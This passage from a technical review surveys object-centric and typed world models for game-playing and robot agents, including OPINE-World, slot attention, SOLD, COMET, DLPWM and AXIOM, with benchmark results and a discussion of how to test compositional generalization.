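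OPINE-World also learns the win condition as a program. When the agent completes a level, a language model turns its current theory of the goal into a true-or-false test on objects. In a simplified version of one game, the test is whether a player is at an unlocked door. In another, it is whether every answer square has the color its neighbors require. The system keeps a test only as long as it agrees with the recorded rewards. If a plan satisfies the test but earns no reward, the failure becomes evidence for a different goal. An observer can read the current goal at any point, but several tests may fit the same rewards, as with EMPA's doors.

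With Claude Opus 4.8, OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 public games and scored 78.4 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8 alone. The 1.5 percent may come from the harder semi-private games, where the foundation usually tests models. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on the type statistics, since the system still scored 58.2 percent and completed 12 games without them.

The remaining 20 points are the best evidence in this work that tracking types is useful. In some games, the version without the statistics repeated familiar actions and never tested the interaction it needed. In another, it failed to apply what it had learned about a class of objects. After 400 actions per game, the full system had reached 66.0 percent and the version without the statistics 53.0 percent. A version that sometimes explored random objects instead of using the statistics did worse than both, at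 39.5 percent. EMPA's results fit the same pattern, since EMPA also needed types to decide what to try next.

Organizing the rules strictly by type did not help. Courtis and colleagues gave several versions of the system the same 757 recorded actions from one game and measured how well the resulting programs predicted 100,000 unseen transitions. One version had to put the rules for each type in that type's own class, or in a class for a relation between types. It made the worst predictions, even though it used more computation on average than the others. Many effects in the game involved several objects, so they didn't belong to any one type. Some runs also committed early to the wrong types, which was hard to repair. The full system made the best predictions, with programs that kept a separate record for each object but often worked out interactions in shared code. These results come from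 a single game, with five runs per version.

### Typed code or better models

Soon after this work, general models began to score well without a purpose-built system around them. The foundation's standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the semi-private games under this setup with 7.78 percent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports standard scores from December of 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz had reported 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

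Memory accounts for another large part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes a threefold increase for GPT-5.6 to keeping the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. Neither setting adds objects, types or a simulator. With a similar setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100 percent.

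A comparison with Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema (unrelated to schema networks), also suggests that the exact form of the world model matters less than it might seem. Schema has the model identify objects and relations first and then write the rules as a program. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.33 to 95.35 percent, while Rodionov's text version reached 95.97 percent with the same model. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort level, and kept the better result, which if anything favored Schema.

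Some developers found that extra structure made their agents worse. Tufa Labs won the competition's first milestone prize with The Duck, an agent in which a small open-weight model plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team found hand-made tools made the model worse, and that it credited its gains to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text. The third-placed team had built a framework with several optional components, and got its best run with all of them turned off. Tufa Labs later won the full competition in December with 72.56 percent. Its results are evidence against hand-designed tools, but not necessarily against world models, since The Duck could still write whatever code it found useful.

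So better models and better memory account for most of the rise in scores, and requiring a simulator adds little once the model is strong. It is less clear whether types matter. Courtis and colleagues ran the only direct tests, using one base model. They found that types helped the agent choose what to explore but hindered it when they were imposed as a strict format for code. No one has run the same comparison with the newest models on unpublished games.

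Better models may also build structured world models themselves, so the two aren't necessarily alternatives. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra, without being required to, turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic models, with logical rules for the mechanics and a private shorthand for tracking the state. A rule in such a shorthand could well apply to every object of a kind, but ARC Prize's description leaves this unclear.

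Where an agent's world model is stored affects how easily an observer can find out what the agent is pursuing. OPINE-World's win condition is a few lines of Python that anyone can read. Under the standard setup, an observer can at least read GPT-6 Astra's notes. The setup in which it scored 99.9 percent preserves reasoning that outsiders can't read, and that reasoning may include the agent's theory of what counts as winning.

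## Neural world models that find objects in images

EMPA and PoE-World received their objects as lists, and OPINE-World wrote code to extract them from a grid of colored cells. A robot's camera, however, supplies only pixels. Neural object-centric models learn without labels to divide an image into slots, then predict how each slot will change. Some agents built this way do much better than agents that encode the whole image at once, especially when a task requires comparing objects. Others do no better, and one did worse even though it predicted future images equally well.

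### How slots compete for an image

Most of these models use slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. A convolutional network, a standard kind of network for images, first turns the picture into N feature vectors, each describing a small region and its position. Slot attention then summarizes them in a much smaller number of slots, K. It draws each slot's starting values at random from the same learned distribution and repeats four steps:

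1. It computes a score Mᵢⱼ for how well feature i matches slot j.
2. It converts each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots: Aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ).
3. For each slot, it averages the features, weighted by the slot's shares: uⱼ = Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is feature i and v is a learned linear function.
4. A small recurrent network combines this average with the slot's old values to produce its new ones.

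Locatello and colleagues used three rounds. Suppose an image of the grid game has a feature that comes from a key, and its scores with three slots are 2, 0 and 0. The first slot gets about 79 percent of the feature and the others about 11 percent each. The slots compete because one slot's share can grow only if the others' shrink. After the update, the first slot resembles the key more closely, so it will probably get more of the key's features in the next round. The procedure is similar to k-means clustering, which also alternates between assigning points to clusters and recomputing the clusters' centers.

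The network learns what to group by redrawing the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, which determines how much that picture contributes at each pixel. Training adjusts all the model's weights to reduce the difference between the sum of the masked pictures and the original image. The model learns whichever groupings make images easy to redraw from a few small vectors, and in simple scenes these usually are the objects, even though nothing in the process defines an object. On CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple shapes, slot attention scored 98.8 percent on a standard measure of agreement with the true grouping of pixels. A version with an ordinary network in place of slot attention scored 60.4 percent.

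A world model also has to track objects over time. Models commonly initialize each frame's slots with the slots from the previous frame. This encourages each slot to stay with the same object, although slots sometimes switch objects.

### One network for every pair

The usual method for predicting how slots change is older than slot attention. *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (2016) introduced a network that takes descriptions of separate objects as input. One function computes the effect of each object on every other object, and a second updates each object using the sum of the effects on it. *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks* (2018) notes that the same two functions apply to all objects and pairs, so the network can handle different numbers of objects.

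In *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models*, Kipf, van der Pol and Welling (2019) combined this idea with learning the objects from pixels. Their model, C-SWM, learns by moving its predicted slots closer to those of the actual next image and pushing the slots of unrelated images away, without redrawing images. According to *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models* (2021), the model predicts the change in each object instead of the object's whole next state.

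C-SWM was a model without an agent. Ugadiarov, Vorobyov and Panov (2023) observed in *Relational Object-Centric Actor-Critic* that nobody had used it to learn a policy, and built an agent called ROCA that did so with a modified version. One step of ROCA's graph network is

Δzᵢ = node(zᵢ, aᵢ, Σ_{j≠i} edge(zᵢ, zⱼ, aᵢ)), with z′ᵢ = zᵢ + Δzᵢ,

where zᵢ is slot i, aᵢ is the action as supplied to that slot, and z′ᵢ is the slot's predicted next value. "Edge" and "node" are small neural networks.

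Suppose the grid game has four slots, for the agent, a wall, a key and the door, and the action is a step right. To update the agent's slot, the model runs the edge network on that slot paired with each of the other three. It adds the three results and passes the sum to the node network, which predicts how the agent's slot will change. If the wall is on the tile to the right, the result for the agent and the wall has to cancel the movement. The model then does the same for the other slots, for a total of 12 edge computations.

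These shared weights resemble a type template because the model stores them once and applies them to every object. Running the networks on particular slots resembles grounding. However, a single template covers every kind of object, so the edge network has to treat walls and keys differently based on the numbers in their slots, and the types are only implicit. What the model learns about one key carries over to another only if their slots share the features the network uses to recognize keys. A key in an unfamiliar color might produce a slot unlike any in training, and the model could then mispredict its behavior. An observer can't list the model's types or check which one an object belongs to.

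Locatello and colleagues chose not to have slots specialize in one class of object, arguing that specialized slots could generalize worse. Other designs separate objects by type. Ugadiarov and colleagues describe an earlier agent that sorts objects into categories without labels and gives each category its own network in the policy. AXIOM uses explicit type codes in its world model.

### From slots to behavior

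In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) reported some of the largest gains from slots. Their agent, also called SOLD, first learns to extract slots from videos of a robot moving at random. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then predicts the next slots from past slots and actions, using the same weights for every slot, as a graph network does. The policy learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps. The main competitor was DreamerV3, a widely used agent that also learns in imagination but describes each scene as a whole. TD-MPC2, another strong agent without objects, plans with its world model.

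In half of the eight robot tasks, the target was always red, or the reddest object present. In the other half, it was the odd one out, such as a single blue block among green ones.

| Success rate (percent) | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | SOLD without slots | SOLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red target: reach | 87.4 | 97.6 | 83.2 | 97.9 |
| Red target: push | 97.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| Red target: pick up | 96.7 | 87.6 | 22.9 | 85.8 |
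| Average, including reaching the reddest object | 81.7 | 84.2 | 55.1 | 89.4 |
| Odd one out: reach | 14.6 | 31.4 | 11.3 | 91.8 |
| Odd one out: push | 70.0 | 12.2 | 10.5 | 80.6 |
| Odd one out: pick up | 33.9 | 9.8 | 0.7 | 56.4 |
| Average, including a reach task with groups of colors | 33.1 | 17.3 | 6.9 | 74.6 |

DreamerV3 was better at pushing and picking up a red block, but SOLD was better at every odd-one-out task, probably because finding the odd one out requires comparing colors, which is easier if each object has its own vector. Comparing SOLD with the version without slots suggests that slots matter a great deal, but probably overstates how much they would add to a good agent, because the version without slots was weak. It picked up the red block only 22.9 percent of the time, against 96.7 percent for DreamerV3. Results for picking up the odd one out also varied widely over the three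 runs.

Mosbach and colleagues also tested SOLD on tasks not designed around separate objects. It succeeded every time at pressing a button and hammering a nail, but earned a return of only 497 out of a possible 1,000 at balancing a pole on a cart.

Slots could help an agent by improving its predictions or by letting its policy concentrate on particular objects. Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) separated these two effects in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, STICA, learns its slots during reinforcement learning, without pretraining, and represents the static background separately. Its policy and value networks score each slot from 0 to 1 for relevance to the decision and multiply their attention to the slot by that score. Nishimoto and Matsubara call this "causality" but say they mean dependency between parts of the network's input, not causal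 inference.

STICA's average return was 12.38 on eight Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated robot with a first-person camera drives to targets or presses buttons among obstacles. DreamerV3 averaged 10.20, and TWM, a transformer world model without object representations, averaged 8.39. DreamerV3 did better than STICA on one of the simplest tasks (19.13 against 13.63). On a separate task that required pushing an object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33 percent of the time and DreamerV3 16 percent.

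The researchers then tested STICA with parts removed on two of the button tasks. An object-centric world model with TWM's policy and value networks was only marginally better than TWM. Policy and value networks that process slots separately helped noticeably, and the relevance scores added a substantial gain. In these tasks, slots seem to have helped mainly by giving the policy separate objects to attend to.

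In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) built ObjectZero from EfficientZeroV2, a strong agent that plans by tree search. They replaced its description of the whole image with slots and its networks with graph networks like ROCA's. They kept most other settings the same, so the comparison between the two agents is fairly clean. ObjectZero performed about as well as EfficientZeroV2 both at touching a target with a robot finger without first touching a distractor and at lifting a block with a robot arm. It learned the reaching task faster than DreamerV3 and did slightly better than DreamerV3 at lifting.

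The same three researchers also worked on COMET, the tree-search agent in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (a separate 2025 tool shares the name). COMET combines the action with each slot individually before predicting the next state. Earlier attempts, in which the network had to generate all the next slots from one action vector, worked poorly. COMET also uses STICA's relevance scores, which its developers describe as learned weights rather than evidence of causation.

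The researchers compared COMET with UniZero, a similar planner that doesn't represent objects, and with several object-centric agents on eight tasks. These included touching a target among distractors, comparing objects, pushing a cube, lifting a block and shooting monsters in a version of the video game *Doom*. Training lasted 500,000 steps on six of the tasks and one or two million on the others. Before averaging the results, the researchers divided each agent's score by the best score any agent achieved on that task. COMET had the highest average early in training, and it learned faster and finished higher on the two comparison tasks. It was about level with the others on the *Doom* task and on pushing one object to a goal, and it didn't get the best score on block lifting. Pretraining may also explain part of its early lead, because its slot encoders had already learned from between 300,000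 and a million images, while UniZero apparently had to learn to process images from scratch.

The relevance scores were an unreliable guide to what the agent was pursuing. On the task of moving to a target object, the value network gave the highest score to the agent's own body. On the *Doom* task, it gave a high score to part of the background.

*Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds more structure to the world model itself. Its model, FIOC-WM, divides each object's description into constant attributes c, such as color and mass, and changing ones d, such as position. Leaving out random noise, it predicts

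dᵢ′ = f_self(dᵢ, cᵢ, a) + Σ_{j ∈ N(i)} f_inter(dᵢ, dⱼ, cⱼ),

where N(i) contains only the objects currently interacting with object i. The model learns this set from data, so a kettle on the far side of the kitchen need not affect the prediction for a light switch. The constant attributes come closest to a type, since they can make the same function treat a heavy object and a light one differently, but they don't sort objects into kinds. A high-level policy then chooses which interaction should happen next, such as arm with kettle and then kettle with stove, and a low-level policy brings it about.

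On Libero, a set of simulated household tasks, the agent succeeded 81 percent of the time. The rate fell to 63 percent when the model assumed every object always interacts with every other, and to 58 percent without the high-level policy. When objects had new combinations of attributes, FIOC-WM scored 76 percent on Libero, against 59 percent for DreamerV3 and 69 percent for TD-MPC2. But on a robot task with cubes and switches, TD-MPC2 scored 95 percent and FIOC-WM 91, so the paper's claim that FIOC-WM consistently generalized better is slightly too strong.

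FIOC-WM's advantage over DreamerV3 in predicting images may have little to do with objects. On the cube-and-switch environment, its error on a measure of visual difference was 0.007, compared with 0.042 for DreamerV3. DINO-WM, which uses pretrained visual features but no slots, had an error of 0.009 there and did slightly better than FIOC-WM in a simulated kitchen (0.035 against 0.038). FIOC-WM also builds its slots from pretrained features, and those features may explain most of its lead over DreamerV3.

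### Good predictions and a failed grasp

In November 2025, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues reported a clear failure in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*. They expected that separate, well-organized descriptions of objects would help a policy handle new combinations of features. Their world model, DLPWM, represents a scene as a set of particles instead of using slot attention, with separate values for each particle's position, depth, size, transparency and appearance.

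DLPWM and DreamerV3 were trained on recorded robot data, including scenes with cubes, rings and L-shaped objects in three colors. Seven of the nine combinations of shape and color were used for training and the other two for testing. On the new combinations, DLPWM reconstructed images more accurately than DreamerV3, with a visual error of 0.064 against 0.096, but when predicting 15 steps ahead, both had an error of 0.118. Neither model did clearly worse on the new combinations than on the familiar ones, so there was little chance for DLPWM to show that it generalizes better. Its prediction error was slightly higher on the new combinations (0.118 against 0.11), but the difference was within the margin of error.

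The researchers trained the policies only to lift a cube. Those that used DLPWM's particles learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and they earned less reward than DreamerV3's policies. It made no difference whether a graph network or a transformer combined the particles. The researchers did not get to test their original idea that such policies would handle new combinations better.

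To find out what went wrong, the researchers examined 39 moments of contact between the robot and an object. The values describing the object changed around contact, as they should when an arm moves it, but they began changing up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was close but hadn't touched anything. A policy that reads these values may react as if the object had moved or changed its appearance. The researchers blame these early changes and particles that occasionally drift to a different object. They suggest also giving the policy a running average of each object's values to smooth out brief errors.

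This explanation is plausible but untested. The disturbances occur in the phase where the policy fails, but the researchers didn't test whether grasping improves without them. They also ran each version only twice. COMET had a related problem on its object-pushing task, where slots became inconsistent and predictions inaccurate once objects were close together. But SOLD picked up red blocks 85.8 percent of the time, and ObjectZero lifted blocks about as well as EfficientZeroV2, so some object-centric agents can handle contact.

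DLPWM shows that image quality is a poor guide to whether a world model is good enough for control. Image-quality metrics cover the whole picture, most of which is table and background. An error of a few pixels at the gripper barely affects these metrics but can make the robot miss its grasp.

### Split objects, merged objects and frozen encoders

Slots don't always correspond to objects. SOLD used three slots for different parts of its robot. This did no obvious harm and could even help track the gripper's jaws. Splitting a key between two slots is more serious, because the transition network then treats the halves as separate objects that happen to move together.

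One cause is that the designer has to choose the number of slots in advance. ObjectZero uses the largest number of objects that can appear, and COMET usually adds one more for the background. In a scene with fewer objects, the spare slots may claim parts of an object that already has one. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *When Slots Compete*. Their method measures how much two slots overlap:

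overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ),

where pₙ and qₙ are the two slots' shares of image region n. If two slots each claim half of the same ten regions and nothing else, the overlap is 2.5/7.5, or one third. When the overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the training data, the method averages the two slots, giving more weight to the one with the larger total share, and adds their shares together.

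Adding this step to an existing model during training raised the average overlap between true objects and their best-matching regions from 44.0 to 47.8 percent on a set of photographs, and from 42.4 to 48.4 percent on computer-generated scenes. *MetaSlot* (2025) also tackles the fixed number of slots, by removing duplicate slots. But Chatzisavvas and colleagues tested their method on still images, not in agents, and even the improved scores were below 50 percent.

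Merging slots also can't fix the opposite error, in which one slot covers two things. COMET's encoder sometimes put the cube and the background in a single slot, which keeps a planner from handling the cube separately. COMET's developers think this error is why the agent did only moderately well at pushing and lifting. OCDreamer, another object-centric agent, did better on these tasks and seemed less affected by poor slots.

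COMET couldn't correct the mistake during reinforcement learning because its encoder was frozen. ROCA and ObjectZero also freeze their encoders after training them on images from random play. But random play may never produce the situations a successful agent will face. A robot moving at random rarely lifts a block, and a random player of the grid game rarely unlocks the door. Mosbach and colleagues compared a frozen encoder with one that kept learning. With the frozen encoder, blocks dissolved in the redrawn images as the robot lifted them. With the other encoder, the redrawn images showed the blocks accurately. However, continued training can change the values that represent a block, so the transition network, reward predictor and policy all have to adjust.

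## AXIOM: discovering object types while playing

AXIOM, which researchers at the company VERSES introduced in 2025, plays simple arcade games from pixels, without neural networks. Unlike most slot-based agents, it gives every slot an explicit type. It also keeps revising its slots, types and rules as it plays. On a benchmark that VERSES designed, it outscored two strong deep learning agents on six of ten games. But when the researchers recolored the objects partway through, AXIOM often failed to recognize them as the same types.

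### One bounce, four mixtures

A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, or components, each with its own probability distribution. AXIOM has four of them:

1. The slot mixture model divides the image among slots. It describes each pixel by its color and position, and the slots compete to explain it, much as in slot attention. Unlike the slots of a neural network, these are readable. Each one holds ten numbers with fixed meanings: the object's position, color, velocity, width and height, and how long it has been out of sight.
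2. The identity mixture model assigns each slot a type, based only on its color, width and height.
3. The transition mixture model stores a shared stock of motions, such as falling or sliding. Each is a linear function, x′ = Dx + b, where x is the object's current state and x′ its next one. Objects of any type can use any motion.
4. The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion comes next. Each component describes a kind of situation: an object's type, position and velocity, the type of the nearest object and the displacement to it, the agent's action, the reward and the motion that followed.

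Suppose AXIOM is playing *Impact*, the benchmark's version of *Breakout*, and sees the ball hit the paddle for the first time. The slot model assigns the ball's pixels to one slot and the paddle's to another, and the identity model gives the two slots different types. The ball is at height 10 with a vertical velocity of −3, so free flight would take it to 7. Instead it appears at 13, moving up. If no stored motion fits, the transition model adds one, such as a function that reverses the vertical velocity. The recurrent model then adds a component that links the situation (a ball, a paddle just below it, the action "left" and no reward) to this new motion.

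The next time the agent simulates a ball approaching the paddle, the recurrent model matches the situation to this component and predicts the bounce, and the transition model calculates where the ball will go. AXIOM's type template for a ball is therefore spread over all the components in which the object's type is "ball", rather than contained in a single rule.

### Adding and merging components

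All four mixtures grow in the same way. For each new observation y, AXIOM calculates how well every existing component c explains it, and adds a component if

max_c E[log p(y | c)] < log p₀(y) + log α.

The left side is the score of the best existing component, averaged over the model's uncertainty about that component. On the right, p₀(y) is the probability density that a blank component would give the observation, and α controls how readily the mixture grows. If α is 0.01, AXIOM adds a component when the best existing one fits the observation less than about a hundredth as well as a blank one would. Otherwise it assigns the observation to the best existing component. The mixtures can have at most 32 slots, 32 types, 500 motions and 5,000 situations.

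This rule lets AXIOM learn from a single event, but the resulting component is too specific. The component for the first bounce includes the ball's position, so it may not match a bounce on the other side of the screen. Every 500 frames, AXIOM therefore looks for similar components to merge. It generates sample data from its own model and keeps a merge only if the model predicts the reward and the next motion in those samples at least as well as before. Merging the components for a bounce on the left and a bounce on the right produces a broader one that also covers the positions in between. DOORMAX generalizes in a similar way when it replaces a digit with an asterisk.

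However, AXIOM merges situations but not types. If red and green fruit behave identically but differ enough in color, they remain two types for the whole run. A merged situation can in principle cover both, so they could come to share a rule, but the identity model would still have no way to represent that they behave alike.

### Ten games in 10,000 steps

AXIOM plans by model predictive control, simulating up to 512 sequences of 32 actions each. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a bonus for how much the recurrent model would learn from it. The bonus comes from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which agents act both to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce their uncertainty.

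The benchmark, Gameworld 10k, gives an agent 10,000 steps to learn each game, or about 12 minutes of human play. Good events add 1 point and bad ones subtract 1. The table compares AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, which has no world model but learns from unusually little data. It shows each agent's total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without merging | AXIOM without the information bonus |
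|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aviate* (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −87 | −71 |
| *Bounce* (*Pong*) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| *Cross* (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −34 | −7 |
| *Drive* (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −67 | −32 |
| *Explode* (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 165 | 190 |
| *Fruits* (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 141 | 200 |
| *Gold* (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 45 | 207 |
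| *Hunt* (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 48 | 216 |
| *Impact* (*Breakout*) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 197 | 181 |
| *Jump* (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −45 | −43 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three agents on six games and tied for the best on *Aviate* and *Jump*. On *Cross* and *Drive* it did worse than both competitors, although *AXIOM* describes the agent as at least on par with them in every game. Its lead on *Gold* and *Hunt* was very large, and more training didn't erase it. After 100,000 steps on *Hunt*, BBF had reached only the level AXIOM reached in 10,000, and DreamerV3 had made no measurable progress. On *Gold*, both leveled off below AXIOM.

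AXIOM is also much smaller, ending up with 0.3 to 1.6 million parameters depending on the game, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3.

Deshpande, Chauhan and Agrawal (2025), in *Verses’ AXIOM*, reran AXIOM and DreamerV3 on all ten games and got scores similar to the original results. DreamerV3 was again ahead on *Cross* and *Drive*, and this time also on *Impact* (204 against 188, well within the variation between runs). They call their work an independent validation, but Agrawal was a research assistant at VERSES. They did not repeat the tests with changed colors and shapes.

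Merging mattered most on *Gold* and *Hunt*, where the player can move freely in two dimensions. Without it, AXIOM lost about three quarters of its score on both, because it had to learn the same interaction separately in different parts of the screen. AXIOM scored higher without the information bonus on eight games, though often by a small margin. This is because the bonus encourages the agent to repeat harmful collisions while they are still informative. The best score on *Cross*, −7, came from an agent that had no bonus and stopped trying to cross the road after being hit by a few cars.

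None of these ablations removed the identity model or gave every object the same type, so the scores don't show how much of the whole system's fast learning is due to types.

### Changing colors and shapes

The researchers tested the types more directly by changing the appearance of every object at step 5,000. In one version, circles and triangles replaced the original squares. AXIOM matched the new shapes to its old types and kept playing about as well as before. This was a fairly easy test, because a slot records an object's shape only as a width and height. A circle with the same width and color as the square it replaced therefore gives the identity model almost the same input.

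Changing the colors of the objects and the background caused more trouble. In *Explode*, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs dropped by a bomber, and AXIOM had learned a separate type for each of the three objects. The researchers turned the bucket blue, the bomber yellow and the bombs pink. AXIOM created new types for the bucket and the bombs, but it gave the bomber the bucket's old type. This is worse than not recognizing the bomber, because the model would apply the bucket's rules to the bomber, including those for how the bucket responds to the agent's actions.

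After the colors changed, AXIOM's reward often fell and then recovered. The researchers plot the reward curves but don't give the size of the drop. They offer two explanations for the recovery, that AXIOM relearns how the new types behave and that it connects them to dynamics it already knows. Both are probably partly right. The stored motions don't belong to any type, so AXIOM can still use the falling motion for a pink bomb, but it has to learn again that pink bombs fall and that catching one earns a point.

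The researchers then helped AXIOM by removing color from the identity model's calculation, so that it assigned types by width and height alone. In *Explode*, this matched the recolored objects to their old types and prevented the drop in reward. It didn't help in *Fruits*, where fruit and rocks have the same shape, or in *Hunt*, where items and obstacles do. This help also depended on a person knowing that the colors had changed. In its article on AXIOM, VERSES says the agent can seamlessly relabel objects when a designer changes their appearance, but the color test doesn't support this for an agent without such help.

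Explicit types also gave AXIOM no clear advantage over its competitors here. DreamerV3 coped with the new shapes and, like AXIOM, sometimes did worse for a while after the color change. Neither change affected BBF, perhaps because it had learned too little by step 5,000 for its performance to drop much. The types did let the researchers diagnose AXIOM's problem, however. They could see that the bomber had the bucket's type and correct the error without retraining anything.

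### Assumptions shared with the games

AXIOM's designers assumed that the world consists of separate objects that move in roughly linear ways and rarely interact, and they built Gameworld 10k to fit these assumptions. Every object in the games is a single-colored shape, at most one interaction happens per frame, and rewards arrive in the same step as the events that cause them. VERSES acknowledges in its article that AXIOM succeeded because its assumptions matched the games. EMPA had a similar advantage.

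One of these assumptions is that an object's next motion depends on at most one other object, the nearest one within a set radius. The choice of radius matters. When the researchers tuned it by hand for each game and left the exact displacement out of the recurrent model, AXIOM's scores rose on nine of the ten games. With these changes, it scored −18 on *Cross* and −22 on *Drive*, ahead of both competitors. But no radius would help if a ball touched a paddle and a brick at once, because the model would consider only one of them.

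The grid game with keys and a door would be difficult for a different reason. The key disappears from the screen once the agent picks it up, and the recurrent model doesn't record whether the agent is holding it. AXIOM would need an extra relation, such as "holding", but it can't create new relations itself.

Because AXIOM assigns types by appearance, it also can't distinguish objects that look alike but behave differently. If half the coins in *Gold* were traps with the same color and size as the rest, AXIOM would assign all the coins one type and could at best learn that touching a coin is sometimes bad. Unlike OPINE-World, AXIOM never uses an object's behavior to check its type. The researchers suggest using position or movement to help identify objects, but leave this for future work.

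Objects with several colors are another problem, because the slot model tends to give each colored part its own slot. VERSES has shown a possible solution on a more detailed version of *Explode*, where a second slot model groups the parts into whole objects. This example only showed how an image could be divided up and did not test how well an agent could play using the result.

A later active inference agent, described in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience and frontal cortical coding* (2026), keeps several mappings between an abstract structure it has learned and particular environments. If none of the mappings explains what it observes, it adds a new one and keeps the structure. This approach might help AXIOM with recoloring. AXIOM could in principle learn a new mapping from colors to its old types instead of creating new types, but this would be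 a substantial change to its identity model.

VERSES has since described Gameworld 10k as directly relevant to ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3's games would test AXIOM's assumptions much harder. For example, a model limited to the nearest object can't express the win condition of the game in which every answer square must match its neighbors' requirements. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, a paper partly from VERSES. They count AXIOM's fast learning as an established result, but describe scaling to more complex environments as only partly achieved and list transfer to new tasks as future work.

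## Testing generalization to new combinations of familiar objects

Unlike AXIOM's color test, which changed how familiar objects looked, a test of compositional generalization combines familiar parts in new ways. For example, an agent that has seen red balls and blue cubes might meet its first red cube. Models that represent objects separately usually do better on such tests, but other models can match them with enough data and computation.

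### What a test can change

A "new combination" can mean at least five different things.

| What changes | Example | What a typed model predicts | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | Eight keys after training with three | The same rules hold for every key | Predictions for each key get worse as keys are added |
| Layout | Walls in new places | Any wall stops the agent | The model predicts that the agent can walk through a wall in a new place |
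| Pairing of attributes | A red cube after red balls and blue cubes | If shape determines behavior, it behaves like a blue cube | The model treats it like a red ball |
| Pairing of kinds | A ball hits a door for the first time | Nothing, unless a more general rule covers both | A confident but wrong prediction |
| Task | Fetching a key after learning to open doors | The same transitions, with a new reward | The agent can't use correct predictions to earn the new reward |

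These predictions assume that the world follows such rules. If only red cubes exploded, an agent wouldn't learn this from experience with red balls and blue cubes.

Grouping objects into types helps least when two types come into contact for the first time. EMPA, for example, has no evidence about what the contact will do until it tries it. A graph network that uses one function for all pairs will still make a prediction, but it may be wrong.

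Many tests change several things at once, including the *Breakout* variation Juggling, *Pong-Alt* and the later levels of ARC-AGI-3 games.

### A split over shapes and colors

Suppose a world contains cubes, balls and rings, each in red, blue or green, making nine kinds of object. The designer holds out the red cube and the blue ball and trains a model on the other seven. Every shape and every color still appears in at least two training combinations. Ferraro and colleagues used a split of the same size.

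If each scene contains two different objects, there are 36 possible scenes. Of these, 21 contain only the seven training objects, 14 pair a training object with a held-out one, and one contains both held-out objects. The 15 scenes with a held-out object test new pairings of attributes. To test whether the model can handle new combinations of familiar objects, the designer must also hold out some of the other 21 scenes. If the designer holds out seven, chosen so that each training object appears in two of them, each object still appears in four of the remaining 14.

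The difficulty of the test depends on how the objects behave. Suppose cubes slide, balls roll and rings stay put, whatever their color. A lookup that stores every training example and copies the most similar one gets the held-out red cube right if it copies the blue cube and wrong if it copies the red ball. If all nine objects behave alike, the lookup passes whichever object it copies, so passing is little evidence of composition. Neither world model in Ferraro and colleagues' experiment did clearly worse on the held-out objects, possibly because the split was easy.

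A split can also be too hard. Training on only the red cube, the blue ball and the green ring would cover every shape and color, but "cubes slide" and "red objects slide" would fit the data equally well, so the data would not determine how a red ball behaves.

### Exchanging objects from a library

Zhao, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling*, defined compositional generalization as a symmetry. In their setup, a library contains N objects and each scene uses K of them. Let σ be a permutation, which exchanges objects in the library for one another. A model T̂ generalizes perfectly if

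T̂(s′ | s, a) = T̂(σ·s′ | σ·s, σ·a)

for every state s, action a, next state s′ and permutation σ. In other words, exchanging the objects must not change the probability of the corresponding event. The average difference between the two sides is the model's equivariance error.

When σ replaces an object, the action may have to change too. In Rush Hour, one of the researchers' two environments, each car moves relative to the direction it faces, so the command "right" moves a north-facing car east. If σ replaces that car with a south-facing one, the command must change to "left" to move the new car east.

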